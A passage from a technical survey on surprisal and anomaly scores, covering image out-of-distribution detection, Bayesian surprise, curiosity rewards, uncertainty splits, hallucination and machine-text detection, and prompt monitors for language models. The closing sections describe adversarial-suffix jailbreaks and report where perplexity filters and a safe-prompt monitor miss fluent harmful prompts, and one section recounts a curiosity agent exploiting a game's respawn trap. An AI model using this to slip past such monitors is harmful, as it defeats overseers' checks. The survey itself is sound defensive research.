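| Minus compressed size (PNG) | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.881 | 0.991 | 0.574 | 0.341 |
| Ratio to background model | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.972 | 0.964 | 0.183 | 0.087 |
| Complexity as a second variable | 0.892 | 0.405 | 0.849 | 0.993 | 0.685 | 0.992 |
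| Noise scaled by similarity | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Similarity alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.945 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Each of the three corrections fixes the reversal on house numbers but scores below 0.5 on at least one other pair. The two-variable detector scored 0.405 on celebrity faces, far below the 0.999 that Osada and colleagues reported with the same type of flow. Kim and Yoon used PNG instead of JPEG2000, and the two groups may also have prepared the images differently.

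Adding noise gave consistently high scores, but similarity alone did as well or slightly better on all six pairs. To show that the flow contributes something, Kim and Yoon replaced the measured similarities with random ones that separated normal from outside images with an AUROC of only about 0.75. When they used these to set the noise for a flow trained on house numbers, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 0.816, compared with 0.759 for the random similarities alone. The flow did add information, but its likelihood had scored 0.997 on that pair without noise. Adding noise based on a poor similarity signal can therefore make a good likelihood much worse at separating the images.

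## Surprise as a change in belief

An ordinary access token has a surprisal of 128 bits, but it provides no new information about the generator that produced it. A monitor can measure how much each item changes its beliefs about where the data come from, rather than correct the surprisal.

### Bayesian surprise

Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, start with an observer who gives each possible model M of the data a prior probability P(M). When data D arrive, Bayes' theorem turns this prior into a posterior, P(M|D). Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence between the two:

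S = Σ P(M|D) log₂(P(M|D)/P(M)).

By Bayes' theorem, P(M|D)/P(M) equals P(D|M)/P(D), so the formula can also be written as

S = log₂(1/P(D)) − Σ P(M|D) log₂(1/P(D|M)).

The first term is the ordinary surprisal of the data, and the second is the average surprisal of the same data under the updated beliefs. Bayesian surprise is therefore the amount by which updating the beliefs reduces the surprisal.

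Suppose an observer thinks every bias of a coin is equally plausible. The observer gives heads a probability of 1/2, so a head has a surprisal of 1 bit. Averaged over the updated beliefs, the surprisal of a head is 0.72 bits, and the difference of 0.28 bits is the Bayesian surprise. Another observer started with the same beliefs but has already seen 99 heads and 99 tails, which gives a Beta(100,100) prior. For this observer, the next head also has a surprisal of 1 bit but a Bayesian surprise of only 0.004 bits.

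*A Computational Theory of Surprise* (Baldi, 2002) earlier used the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which would make the first observer's surprise 0.44 bits. The two versions give nearly the same value when beliefs barely change, but figures from different papers are not always comparable.

Baldi's main example is the random static, or snow, on an untuned television. Suppose a viewer gives snow a prior probability of 1 in 1,024, and each frame of snow has 100,000 pixels that are black or white at random. The first frame has a surprisal of 100,010 bits. After seeing it, the viewer is convinced that the television is showing snow, so the Bayesian surprise is 10 bits. The second frame has a surprisal of 100,000 bits and a Bayesian surprise of almost zero, because the viewer already expects snow.

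Bayesian surprise depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) describes a viewer who speaks no English and thinks of both CNN and the BBC as channels they cannot understand. Seeing one channel instead of the other hardly changes this viewer's beliefs. Another observer could treat every possible picture as a separate hypothesis. Each hypothesis would predict its own picture with certainty, so no surprisal would remain after the update and every frame of snow would have 100,000 bits of Bayesian surprise. To ignore expected randomness, a monitor needs hypotheses about the source of the data rather than its exact content.

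For the access token, the hypotheses could be that the generator works correctly or that it has the fault described in the first section. A faulty generator returns thirty-two zeros one time in 1,024, and the prior probability of the fault is 2⁻³⁰. The table compares three strings that might appear as the token.

| String | Surprisal (bits) | Surprisal under updated beliefs (bits) | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
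|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token | 128 | 128 | 0 |
| Thirty-two zeros | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| English sentence | 634 | 634 | 0 |

Including the fault makes the zeros more probable than any other token, so their surprisal falls to 40 bits. They still have high Bayesian surprise, because they make it almost certain that the generator is faulty. The English sentence has no Bayesian surprise, because it is equally improbable under both hypotheses. Itti and Baldi regard such an outlier as a false positive, since it does not help the observer choose between hypotheses. In a security monitor, it more likely means the list of hypotheses is incomplete, so the monitor should also check surprisal.

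Bayesian surprise, like a likelihood ratio, does not depend on the choice of coordinates, so a monitor that records seconds and one that records requests per second measure the same surprise.

Bayesian surprise also fades as the observer learns. Baldi shows that in simple cases, the surprise of each new observation falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observations so far. This lets a monitor stop reacting to harmless noise, but it would also stop reacting to a lasting fault, so it must keep the alarm from the first change active until someone investigates.

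### Where people look

Itti and Baldi tested whether Bayesian surprise predicts what attracts human attention. They tracked the eyes of eight people watching 50 clips of television, video games and outdoor scenes. The clips lasted just over 25 minutes in total. Four people watched each clip, and the eight made 10,192 rapid eye movements in total. A computer model calculated the surprise at every point on the screen from simple features such as colour and motion. The researchers then compared the surprise at the points where people looked with the surprise at random points.

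About 72% of the eye movements went to places more surprising than average. When all four viewers looked at the same place, the figure rose to 84%. Surprise distinguished the places viewers looked at from random ones almost 20% better than the next best measure, which detected outliers, and 60% better than local entropy. A screen of randomly changing coloured pixels has high entropy throughout, but it soon stops being surprising.

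The 72% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of random points would also be more surprising than average. The comparison between the measures is more informative because the researchers scored each measure against random points.

### The noisy-television problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. If the rewards are rare, the agent may never find one. Researchers therefore sometimes add a curiosity reward, which is larger when the agent's model predicts the next observation badly. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines this reward as the surprisal of the next observation and approximates it by the squared prediction error.

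An unfamiliar room gives a high reward at first, but the reward falls as the model learns to predict the room. A television that changes channel at random remains unpredictable. With 1,024 equally likely channels, even a perfect model would have a surprisal of 10 bits at every change. The agent can therefore earn more by changing channels than by exploring, which researchers call the noisy-television problem.

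Burda and colleagues built a virtual maze of nine rooms to test this. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal, and its only ordinary reward was one point for reaching it. Without curiosity, the agent never found the goal, but with curiosity it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel. This made learning much slower, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training.

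Burda and colleagues point out that an agent can get stuck even without true randomness, if its model is too simple to learn a pattern or if the agent cannot see everything that affects the outcome.

One remedy is to reward improvement in the model's predictions rather than the size of their error. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares several curiosity rewards in a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells show a predictable pattern, and the other half show 200 new random bits on every visit, so even the best possible model has an average error of about 7.07 on them. With Jürgen Schmidhuber's original 1991 reward for prediction error, the model still had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable cells after 35,000 steps, so it had apparently learned almost nothing about them. With his later reward for improvement, the error was 2.94.

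As another remedy, *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) suggests rewarding the change in prediction error from one step to the next. The error rises when the agent turns to the television and falls when it looks away. The gain and loss in reward largely cancel, so the agent has little reason to keep watching.

### Subtracting the predicted noise

Rewarding excess surprisal would also solve the problem, because a perfect model of the television has an average excess surprisal of zero. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use this idea with squared errors. For each value in the next observation, their network predicts a mean and a variance. The reward is the average over all values of

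(observed value − predicted mean)² − η × predicted variance,

where η sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract.

Nobody tells the network which observations are noisy. It learns the variance by minimising a loss of the form

squared error / (2 × variance) + (λ/2) × ln(variance).

A higher predicted variance reduces the first term, which penalizes errors, but raises the second. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error. If η is also 1, random observations then earn no reward on average.

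The researchers first tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits. If the first digit was a 0, the second was the same image. If it was a 1, the second was a random digit from 2 to 9. Under plain squared error, the random pairs kept earning a much larger reward. When the researchers subtracted the predicted variance, both kinds of pair eventually earned the same reward.

They then tested agents in simple mazes where one action filled about half of the next observation with random values. The random values greatly reduced the exploration of an agent rewarded for squared error, but hardly affected one with the variance correction. In Super Mario and Space Invaders, an extra action replaced the next frame with random CIFAR-10 photographs. The corrected agent did better than three other curiosity methods with this distraction, but worse than two of them without it.

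A similar trap occurs naturally in Bank Heist, an Atari game in which the player drives through a maze robbing banks. Leaving the maze and re-entering moves the banks to new random places. An agent trained only on curiosity learned to do this repeatedly. It also scored well, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of its car. The corrected agent visited more of the maze but scored fewer points, so the game's score was a poor measure of exploration.

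The correction relies on the network's estimate of the noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that this estimate may be unreliable for observations unlike the training data. If a monitor's network predicts a high variance for unfamiliar input, subtracting that variance can hide the anomaly the monitor should detect.

### Splitting the uncertainty of a forecast

Estimating epistemic uncertainty directly would avoid having to subtract the noise. The usual method considers several models and compares their forecasts. If Y is the next observation and M is the unknown correct model, the entropy of the average forecast splits into two parts:

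H(Y) = E_M[H(Y|M)] + I(Y; M).

The first part is the expected entropy, the average entropy of the individual models' forecasts, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between the observation and the model, which represents epistemic uncertainty. The mutual information is also the expected Bayesian surprise, the average amount by which the next observation will change the observer's beliefs. For the coin of unknown bias, the total of 1 bit splits into 0.72 bits of expected entropy and 0.28 bits of mutual information. After 99 heads and 99 tails, the split is 0.996 bits and 0.004 bits.

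Engineers can't consider every possible neural network, so they train an ensemble, a small group of networks that start from different random settings. They calculate the entropy of the average forecast and subtract the average entropy of the individual forecasts. The table shows this calculation for two models that forecast a coin toss.

| Chance of heads in the two forecasts | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
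|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1% and 99% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99% and 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average forecast, but only the second shows disagreement. In a small simulation, Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained an ensemble on a function that was a smooth wave in one region and random in another. Disagreement eventually fell in both regions because the models learned the wave and came to predict similar averages for the noise. A single network's predicted variance fell to zero on the wave but stayed high in the random region.

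For an access token, every model in a well-trained ensemble gives each possible digit a probability of 1/16. The expected entropy is 4 bits per digit and the mutual information is zero, so a monitor can recognise the position as expected randomness before the token appears. But mutual information depends only on the forecasts, so it is also zero if the token turns out to be thirty-two zeros, and the monitor must examine the token itself to catch this.

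### An ensemble score for whole images

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, applied the idea of disagreement to likelihoods. They trained five generative models on the same data and scored each image with the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

WAIC(x) = mean of log *p*(x) − variance of log *p*(x),

where the mean and variance are taken over the five models. A low score marks an anomaly. Like likelihood regret, WAIC tests how stable the likelihood of an image is, but it compares separately trained models instead of refitting one to the image.

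By the earlier estimate, the average log-likelihood of house numbers is about 3,300 bits higher than that of photographs, or 2,290 in natural logarithms. Suppose the five log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of 10 for a photograph and 50 for a house number, so the variances are 100 and 2,500. Subtracting the variances lowers the house number's score by 2,400 more than the photograph's, which is just enough to correct the reversal.

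The table gives the AUROCs that Choi and colleagues reported for Glow models trained on CIFAR-10. Those in the middle column are based on distance from the sphere where typical samples from the flow's bell curve should lie.

| Outside data | Likelihood | Distance from the typical sphere | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.075 | 0.744 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | 0.756 | 0.229 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels | 0.938 | 0.123 | 0.956 |

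The gain was smaller on other data. For an autoencoder trained on pictures of clothes, the AUROC for handwritten digits rose from 0.423 to 0.766. On credit card fraud data, WAIC scored 0.947 and a single model's likelihood scored 0.946.

Choi and colleagues found the image results puzzling. When they fitted an ensemble of bell curves to samples from another bell curve, WAIC was highest at the centre, just like the likelihood, so it should have accepted images that are too likely. They attribute the discrepancy to the five Glow models, whose likelihoods varied more for house numbers and faces than for photographs.

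Nalisnick and colleagues report in their paper on typicality that they could not replicate this performance, and that nobody has given a rigorous argument for why WAIC should measure how well an item fits a model. They had earlier found that averaging five Glow models barely changed the likelihoods, but this does not settle whether WAIC works, because they did not use the variance.

WAIC may give unstable results for two reasons. If the log-likelihoods follow a bell curve, a variance estimated from five models has a standard error of about 71% of the true variance. WAIC also subtracts a squared quantity from an unsquared one, so switching from natural logarithms to bits would give the variance 1.44 times as much weight and could change the ranking. Given the failed replication, the AUROC of 1.000 for house numbers is weak evidence that a monitor could rely on WAIC.

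### Why the split can fail

Models trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. Suppose three classifiers use a single measurement *x*, and their log-odds for one class are 0.8*x*, *x* and 1.2*x*. At *x* = 1, their forecasts are 69%, 73% and 77%, and the mutual information is about 0.004 bits. The ensemble is less uncertain at *x* = 10, even though that is far beyond any training data. All three forecasts exceed 99.9%, and the mutual information falls to about 0.0001 bits.

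The split also depends on which models the observer considers. Suppose a source alternates strictly between heads and tails, but the observer considers only coins with a fixed bias. After 1,000 tosses, the forecast still has about 1 bit of expected entropy and less than 0.001 bits of mutual information. The observer would call the source random, although a model that used the last toss could predict the next one perfectly. Weak pseudorandom generators pose the same problem.

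In 2023, Lisa Wimmer and colleagues questioned whether mutual information measures ignorance. One of their requirements is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest when the observer considers every forecast equally plausible. For the coin, mutual information is only 0.28 bits in that case. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the observer knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal chance, even though this observer has ruled out every other bias. Mutual information is higher here because a single toss would reveal which coin it is. It measures how much the observer can learn from the next observation, which is different from how little the observer knows.

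The two parts can also rise and fall together. Suppose two models' odds always differ by a factor of about 7.4. If their forecasts are 27% and 73%, the expected entropy is 0.84 bits and the mutual information is 0.16 bits. If their forecasts are 95.3% and 99.3%, the expected entropy is 0.17 bits and the mutual information is 0.013 bits. Mutual information is less than a tenth as large in the second case, even though the odds differ by the same factor, because both models are close to certain. A monitor that compares mutual information across inputs may therefore mostly measure how close the average forecast is to 50%.

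In 2024, Bálint Mucsányi and colleagues compared many ways of estimating uncertainty, including ensembles, on ImageNet. They found that no existing method gave two estimates that each responded to only one kind of uncertainty.

### Separating the two in language models

A language model can be uncertain about its next word because many words would be correct or because it lacks the information to pick the right one. A model asked to name any city in France may spread its probability over dozens of cities, all of them correct. It may spread its probability just as widely when asked for the birthplace of an obscure poet, because it lacks that information. The two distributions can have the same entropy, but only the second is a reason to distrust the answer.

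Training several large language models just to compare them takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for substitutes. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024), Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues used a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If a small model is uncertain about the next token but the large one is confident, the small model's uncertainty probably comes from a lack of knowledge. They trained linear classifiers on the small model's internal activations to predict these cases. The classifiers were accurate and also worked on kinds of text they had not been trained on.

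This suggests that a model's activations contain information about gaps in what it has learned that its entropy alone does not reveal. But the method measures only what the larger model has learned and the smaller one has not. If neither has learned a fact, their uncertainty about it looks like randomness. Both models should be uncertain about every digit of an access token, so the method would correctly treat the digits as unpredictable.

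Also in 2024, Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed a method that needs only one model. They ask a question, add one of the model's answers to the prompt, and ask again. If the model has learned that several answers are correct, adding one of them to the prompt should hardly change its forecast, but if it has not learned the answer, the suggested one may become much more likely. The mutual information between successive answers measures this effect and gives a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty.

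Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model first gives each a probability of 1/2. The mutual information between its first and second answers is zero if the second is still 50–50 regardless of the first, and 0.53 bits if the model repeats the first answer 90% of the time. For a coin of unknown bias, seeing one head raises the predicted probability of another to 2/3, which gives 0.08 bits. A language model may also repeat a suggestion because its training rewarded agreement, and the method could then misclassify deference as ignorance.

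Other methods try to detect hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, without separating the two uncertainties. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, compare the entropies in a new answer with those in answers known to be correct. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the entropy of every token in the correct answers.
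2. For a new answer, find the share of these entropies that are no higher than the answer's average entropy, and the share that are no higher than its maximum.
3. Multiply the two shares and take the square root. A high score suggests a hallucination.

If the shares are 70% and 95%, the score is 0.82. The researchers tested the method on ten language models and eight sets of questions, with 500 answers for each combination. It did better than other methods that use only a single answer's token probabilities, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that generate several answers.

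Most of these questions have one correct answer, so high entropy is likely to mean ignorance. That would not hold for an answer containing a fresh access token. Each hexadecimal digit has an entropy of 4 bits, far above that of most words in a factual answer, so a correctly generated access token would probably get a high score. Long answers are also more likely to contain a token with unusually high entropy by chance. If 1% of tokens in correct answers exceed some level, at least one token will exceed it in about 10% of ten-token answers and 63% of hundred-token answers.

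Semantic entropy removes one harmless kind of randomness, the choice of wording. The method generates several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy over the groups. The result is zero for ten differently worded answers that all name Paris, but 3.3 bits for ten answers that each name a different French city, even if the question allowed any of them.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 hallucination detectors, including semantic entropy, on 17 data sets covering question answering, summaries, code and calls to external tools. How well a detector worked depended on the task and the language model. Access to a model's internal activations raised the best achievable performance but did not reliably improve results.

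## Monitoring what goes into a language model

A language model calculates a probability for each token it reads or writes, so a monitor can measure the surprisal of a prompt before the model answers it. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published an attack that gave engineers a reason to do this. In the attack, a program adds a string of tokens to a forbidden request and adjusts the string until the model complies. The resulting strings usually look like gibberish, which has a high surprisal.

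### Perplexity filters

Most filters of this kind measure perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal per token in bits. A perplexity of 1,000 corresponds to about 10 bits per token, as if each token were chosen from 1,000 equally likely options.

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2, a small early language model, to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts made with this attack and about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, and the best single cut-off was also about 1,000. But some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times as high as the attacks'. These were mostly single words or short phrases containing foreign words, mathematics, code, spelling mistakes or unusual symbols.

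A random key has the same effect. Suppose a user pastes a 40-character key, with each character drawn at random from 64 symbols, and the model reads the characters in pairs. Each pair has 64 × 64 = 4,096 equally likely values, so its surprisal is 12 bits and the key alone has a perplexity of 4,096.

Alon and Kamfonas reduced the false alarms by training a classifier on both perplexity and length. Length helps because the attacks attach a long string to a complete request, while many of the ordinary prompts with very high perplexities were short. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set and raised the F2 score from 87% to 94%. This score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, giving more weight to the first. Length would not help distinguish a long list of pasted keys from an attack, because both are long and have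 high perplexity.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a simpler filter with five chat models. They set the cut-off at the highest perplexity among a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so that only the added strings would trigger it. The filter caught nearly every attack, but it also flagged 6% of the ordinary prompts in AlpacaEval, a standard set of instructions. Another version scored the prompt in stretches of ten tokens, so that a short strange passage would not be averaged with the rest of the prompt. It flagged 9% of the ordinary prompts. The rates for individual models ranged from about 2.5% to 16%. Jain and colleagues thought that rejecting one ordinary prompt in ten was untenable, but that a filter could usefully select prompts for other checks.

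Harmful prompts written in fluent language pass perplexity filters. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) recorded no alarms from one such filter in 3,000 tests.

*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a method that flags individual tokens instead of whole prompts. An engineer can see which passage triggered the alert, but the method can still flag a random key because it stands out from the words around it.

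### Subtracting the expected surprisal

Perplexity filters flag keys because they ignore how much surprisal the model predicted. A better score adds up the excess surprisal over the whole prompt and compares the total with how much it would vary by chance. At position *i*, let sᵢ be the surprisal of the token that appears and Hᵢ the entropy of the model's forecast. The variance of the surprisal under that forecast is

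Vᵢ = Σ *p*(x) (log₂(1/*p*(x)) − Hᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The score is

Z = Σ (sᵢ − Hᵢ) / √(Σ Vᵢ).

The variances add even though the tokens of a text depend on one another. If the forecasts are correct, the expected excess at each position is zero whatever came before it. The product of the excesses at two different positions therefore averages zero, leaving only the individual variances. For prompts that follow the forecasts, Z is around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1, whatever their length. No model's forecasts are exactly right, so an engineer still has to set the cut-off using ordinary prompts.

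Suppose that whenever the model predicts prose, it gives one word a probability of 1/2 and each of 16 others a probability of 1/32. The most likely word has a surprisal of 1 bit and each of the others has a surprisal of 5 bits, so the entropy is 3 bits and the variance is 4. When the model predicts the key, every pair of characters has a surprisal of exactly 12 bits, so the entropy is 12 bits and the variance is zero.

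The table compares three prompts of 25 tokens. Two contain five words, with a total surprisal of 17 bits, followed by the 20 pairs of the key. In one, the model predicts the key from the start. In the other, it predicts prose for the first three pairs, which have a surprisal of 22 bits each, before adapting to the key.

| Prompt | Surprisal (bits) | Expected surprisal (bits) | Standard deviation (bits) | Perplexity | Z |
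|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key where the model predicted one | 257 | 255 | 4.5 | 1,240 | 0.4 |
| Key where the model predicted prose | 287 | 228 | 5.7 | 2,860 | 10.4 |
| Prose that always uses the likeliest word | 25 | 75 | 10.0 | 2 | −5.0 |

A perplexity filter with a cut-off of 1,000 flags both keys, while Z clearly distinguishes the unexpected one. Z also keeps evidence that total surprisal can lose when a model adapts to random digits in prose. After the model adapts, the remaining pairs add nothing to the excess or the variance, so the first three still stand out.

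The forecasts imply that about half the words should be less likely ones. The prose is more predictable than that, so its score is negative. A monitor can therefore detect some unexpected regularity by flagging strongly negative scores.

A monitor that compares surprisal with entropy would still miss a key of forty As. As long as the model gives every pair the same probability, AA has a surprisal of 12 bits, like any other pair. If the model then raises the probability of AA to 1/2, the excess at that position is −6 bits, which is only one standard deviation below zero. Once the model is sure of AA, the surprisal and the entropy are both close to zero. The whole prompt has a Z of about −0.5, well within the normal range. To catch this key, a monitor needs a fixed code for patterns, like the one used to calculate randomness deficiency.

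Z is also unreliable for prompts that contain little except a key. If every position has zero variance, Z is undefined. If the variance is tiny, a small error in the forecasts can trigger an alarm. Suppose the model underestimates the surprisal of each pair by 0.1 bits and predicts a variance of 0.01 for each. Over 20 pairs, the excess is 2 bits and the standard deviation is 0.45 bits, so a harmless key gets a Z of 4.5. Adding a small constant to the variance would prevent this.

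### Detecting machine-written text

The best evidence for this score comes from a related task, detecting text written by language models. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula with the sign reversed, so unusually predictable text gets a high score. The researchers had five language models continue human-written news reports, encyclopedia passages and stories from the first 30 tokens. Likelihood alone distinguished human from machine text with an AUROC of 0.868, entropy alone with 0.505, and the combined score with 0.989. Predicted probabilities were not available for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the researchers scored text from those two using other models and got an AUROC of 0.934.

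Human text scored around 0 and machine text around 3. By the derivation above, text drawn exactly from the model's forecasts should also average 0. A score of 3 suggests that the detector is picking up unexpected regularity, with likely words appearing more often than the forecasts predicted. This happens when the program generating the text is set to exclude unlikely words.

In *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in 5,400 pairs of texts, although the machine text averaged only 1.43. They argue that stock phrases, which both people and models use, dilute the difference. When they counted only the least probable tokens in each text, the machine average rose to 2.18 and the human average stayed near 0. Long prompts may dilute a monitor's score in the same way.

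In 2024, Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues introduced Binoculars, which divides a text's surprisal by the expected surprisal instead of subtracting one from the other. It calculates the expected surprisal as a cross-entropy, which is the average surprisal, under one model, of tokens drawn from another model's forecasts. This helps when an odd prompt makes machine text look surprising. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for text about a capybara astrophysicist. The answer contains improbable combinations of words, so a detector that cannot see the prompt may mistake it for human writing.

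Suppose the machine-written capybara text averages 5 bits of surprisal per token and ordinary human prose averages 4.5. Judged by surprisal alone, the capybara text would seem more likely to be human-written. But the strange context also makes the forecasts less certain, so the cross-entropy might be 6.2 bits for the capybara text and 4.5 bits for the prose. Dividing surprisal by cross-entropy gives 0.81 for the capybara text and 1.00 for the prose, and the lower ratio correctly identifies the machine's text.

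By 2026, both methods had become much less reliable. In *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) had five newer models write text in response to an instruction that the detectors could not see. The table compares their average AUROCs over seven collections of text with those of Bao and colleagues.

| Score | Older models continuing a text | Newer models following a hidden instruction |
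|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.868 | 0.772 |
| Entropy | 0.505 | 0.812 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.989 | 0.588 |
| Binoculars | not tested | 0.599 |

The two tests also used different scoring models. Bao and colleagues used the model that had written each text, while Wang and colleagues used a small separate model. When Wang and colleagues switched to the source model, two-model detectors such as these again did best. But the instruction also mattered. With the separate model, the detectors did far better on text that a model had written without an instruction.

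Wang and colleagues found that instructions hardly changed the surprisal of machine text but lowered its cross-entropy. Suppose human text has a surprisal and an expected surprisal of 4 bits per token, so its excess is zero, while machine text has a surprisal of 3 bits. If the expected surprisal of the machine text is 3.8 bits, its excess is −0.8 bits, which is easy to distinguish from zero. If the expected surprisal falls to 3.2 bits, the excess is only −0.2 bits, so subtracting the expected surprisal has removed most of the 1-bit difference it was supposed to reveal.

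Their own detector measures how sharply the entropy rises and falls along a text, relative to its average. It reached an AUROC of 0.871 overall but only 0.563 on answers to biomedical questions. They also found that Fast-DetectGPT performed about the same without dividing by the standard deviation. All their texts were prose, so this does not show that a monitor can skip this step when some prompts contain keys.

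### Detecting training data

Researchers use similar scores to find out whether a model was trained on a particular text, such as a private document or a leaked test question. Low surprisal alone is ambiguous, because a model can also predict a common phrase in a document it wasn't trained on.

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in a text, usually the bottom 20%. Its average AUROC was 0.72. A later version, Min-K%++, first corrects the score of each token. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives the formula, which in the notation above is

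−(sᵢ − Hᵢ) / √Vᵢ.

Under the earlier forecasts for prose, the most likely word scores 1 and any other word scores −1. A high average over the selected tokens suggests that the text was in the training data. Because each token has its own divisor, the score is undefined at any position where all tokens are equally likely, while Z is undefined only if this holds at every position.

The zlib ratio, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used in 2021, divides a text's surprisal by its compressed size. Since zlib uses DEFLATE, the earlier figures for 32-character passages also give this ratio. It is 0.1 for ordinary prose and 0.5 for a legitimate access token, but 1.2 for random digits in prose, 2.4 for an English sentence in the token's place and 4.0 for thirty-two zeros. A prompt monitor with a cut-off of 1 would sort all five correctly. If the model adapts to the random digits, their ratio drops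 to 0.55 and the monitor misses them, as it also does when it subtracts the compressed size.

*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts an adjustable share of the entropy from each token's surprisal, sᵢ − λHᵢ, and counts each token only where it first appears. This method improved on the average AUROC of existing detectors by up to 3.5%.

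Ke and colleagues also work out when subtracting the entropy helps. Let ΔL be the difference in average surprisal between a text from outside the training data and one from inside it, and let ΔH be the corresponding difference in entropy. The corrected difference is ΔL − λΔH. If ΔH averages zero, the correction leaves the average difference unchanged. It also makes the difference less variable, provided that

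0 < λ < 2 Cov(ΔL, ΔH) / Var(ΔH).

If ΔH has a variance of 1 and its covariance with ΔL is 0.6, the best λ is 0.6, and subtracting the full entropy (λ = 1) still helps. If the covariance is only 0.4, subtracting the full entropy makes the difference more variable. The requirement that ΔH average zero helps explain why Fast-DetectGPT failed on instructed text. The newer models' text had a lower expected surprisal than human text, so subtracting expected surprisal shrank the average difference between the two. An engineer could check both conditions on known examples before choosing λ for a prompt monitor.

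Benchmarks for detecting training data can be misleading. *Gap-K%* (2026) describes two common ones, WikiMIA and MIMIR. WikiMIA uses dates to decide which Wikipedia texts a model could have seen, so a detector could succeed by recognising recent events rather than what the model had read. MIMIR is designed to make the texts a model has seen and those it hasn't as similar as possible.

### Distance from safe prompts

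Other monitors measure how far a prompt's meaning is from that of known safe prompts, instead of measuring the prompt's likelihood. *Trust The Typical* describes one called T3, which trains on about 40,000 instructions and conversations that its developers treat as safe, and on no examples labelled as harmful. Three neural networks each convert a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together.

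For each safe reference prompt, T3 draws a ball just large enough to contain a fixed number of its nearest neighbours among the other reference prompts. It does the same for each prompt under test, using the other prompts under test as neighbours. This gives four measurements for each tested prompt:

- Precision records whether the prompt lies inside the ball of any reference prompt.
- Density measures how many of those balls contain it.
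- Recall is the share of reference prompts that lie inside the tested prompt's own ball.
- Coverage records whether at least one reference prompt does.

T3 uses four measurements from each of three networks, which gives 12 numbers per prompt. It learns which combinations of these numbers are common among safe prompts and flags prompts with rare combinations. Despite the paper's title, T3 differs from a test based on the typical set because it does not compare surprisal with entropy.

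The paper tests T3 on 18 benchmarks and reports the false positive rate at 95% detection (the share of safe prompts flagged when the cut-off catches 95% of the harmful ones). On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, T3's rate is 2.0%, compared with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a safety classifier described in the text as the best baseline. Three other baselines in the paper's table have lower rates than DuoGuard, though still far above T3's: 51.7% for the Perspective API, a commercial filter for abusive comments; 53.2% for the classifier PolyGuard; and 70.0% for a version of Llama Guard, another classifier.

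The researchers may have swapped the safe and harmful prompts when calculating these rates. In a test with 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, T3's rate was 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 but not a whole number out of 250. On OR-Bench, with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones, one version's rate was 22.17%, which is 133 out of 600 but not a whole number out of 1,500. Nearly all the other methods' rates on OR-Bench fit the same pattern. If the groups were swapped throughout, the 2.0% on OffensEval is the share of harmful texts that T3 missed when it flagged 5% of safe prompts. On 10,000 safe prompts, that would mean 500 false alarms instead of 200. T3 would still compare favourably with the other methods, and the AUROCs would not change.

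A monitor that checks one prompt at a time may also do worse than these tests suggest, because recall and coverage depend on the other prompts under test. If the researchers scored all the tweets together, each tweet's nearest neighbours were other tweets, which would have made the group easier to recognise, an advantage that a single incoming prompt lacks. Without these two measurements, the reported rate on four benchmarks rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%.

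T3 is fast enough for live use. Checking a small language model's output every 20 words increased generation time by 1.5% for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000.

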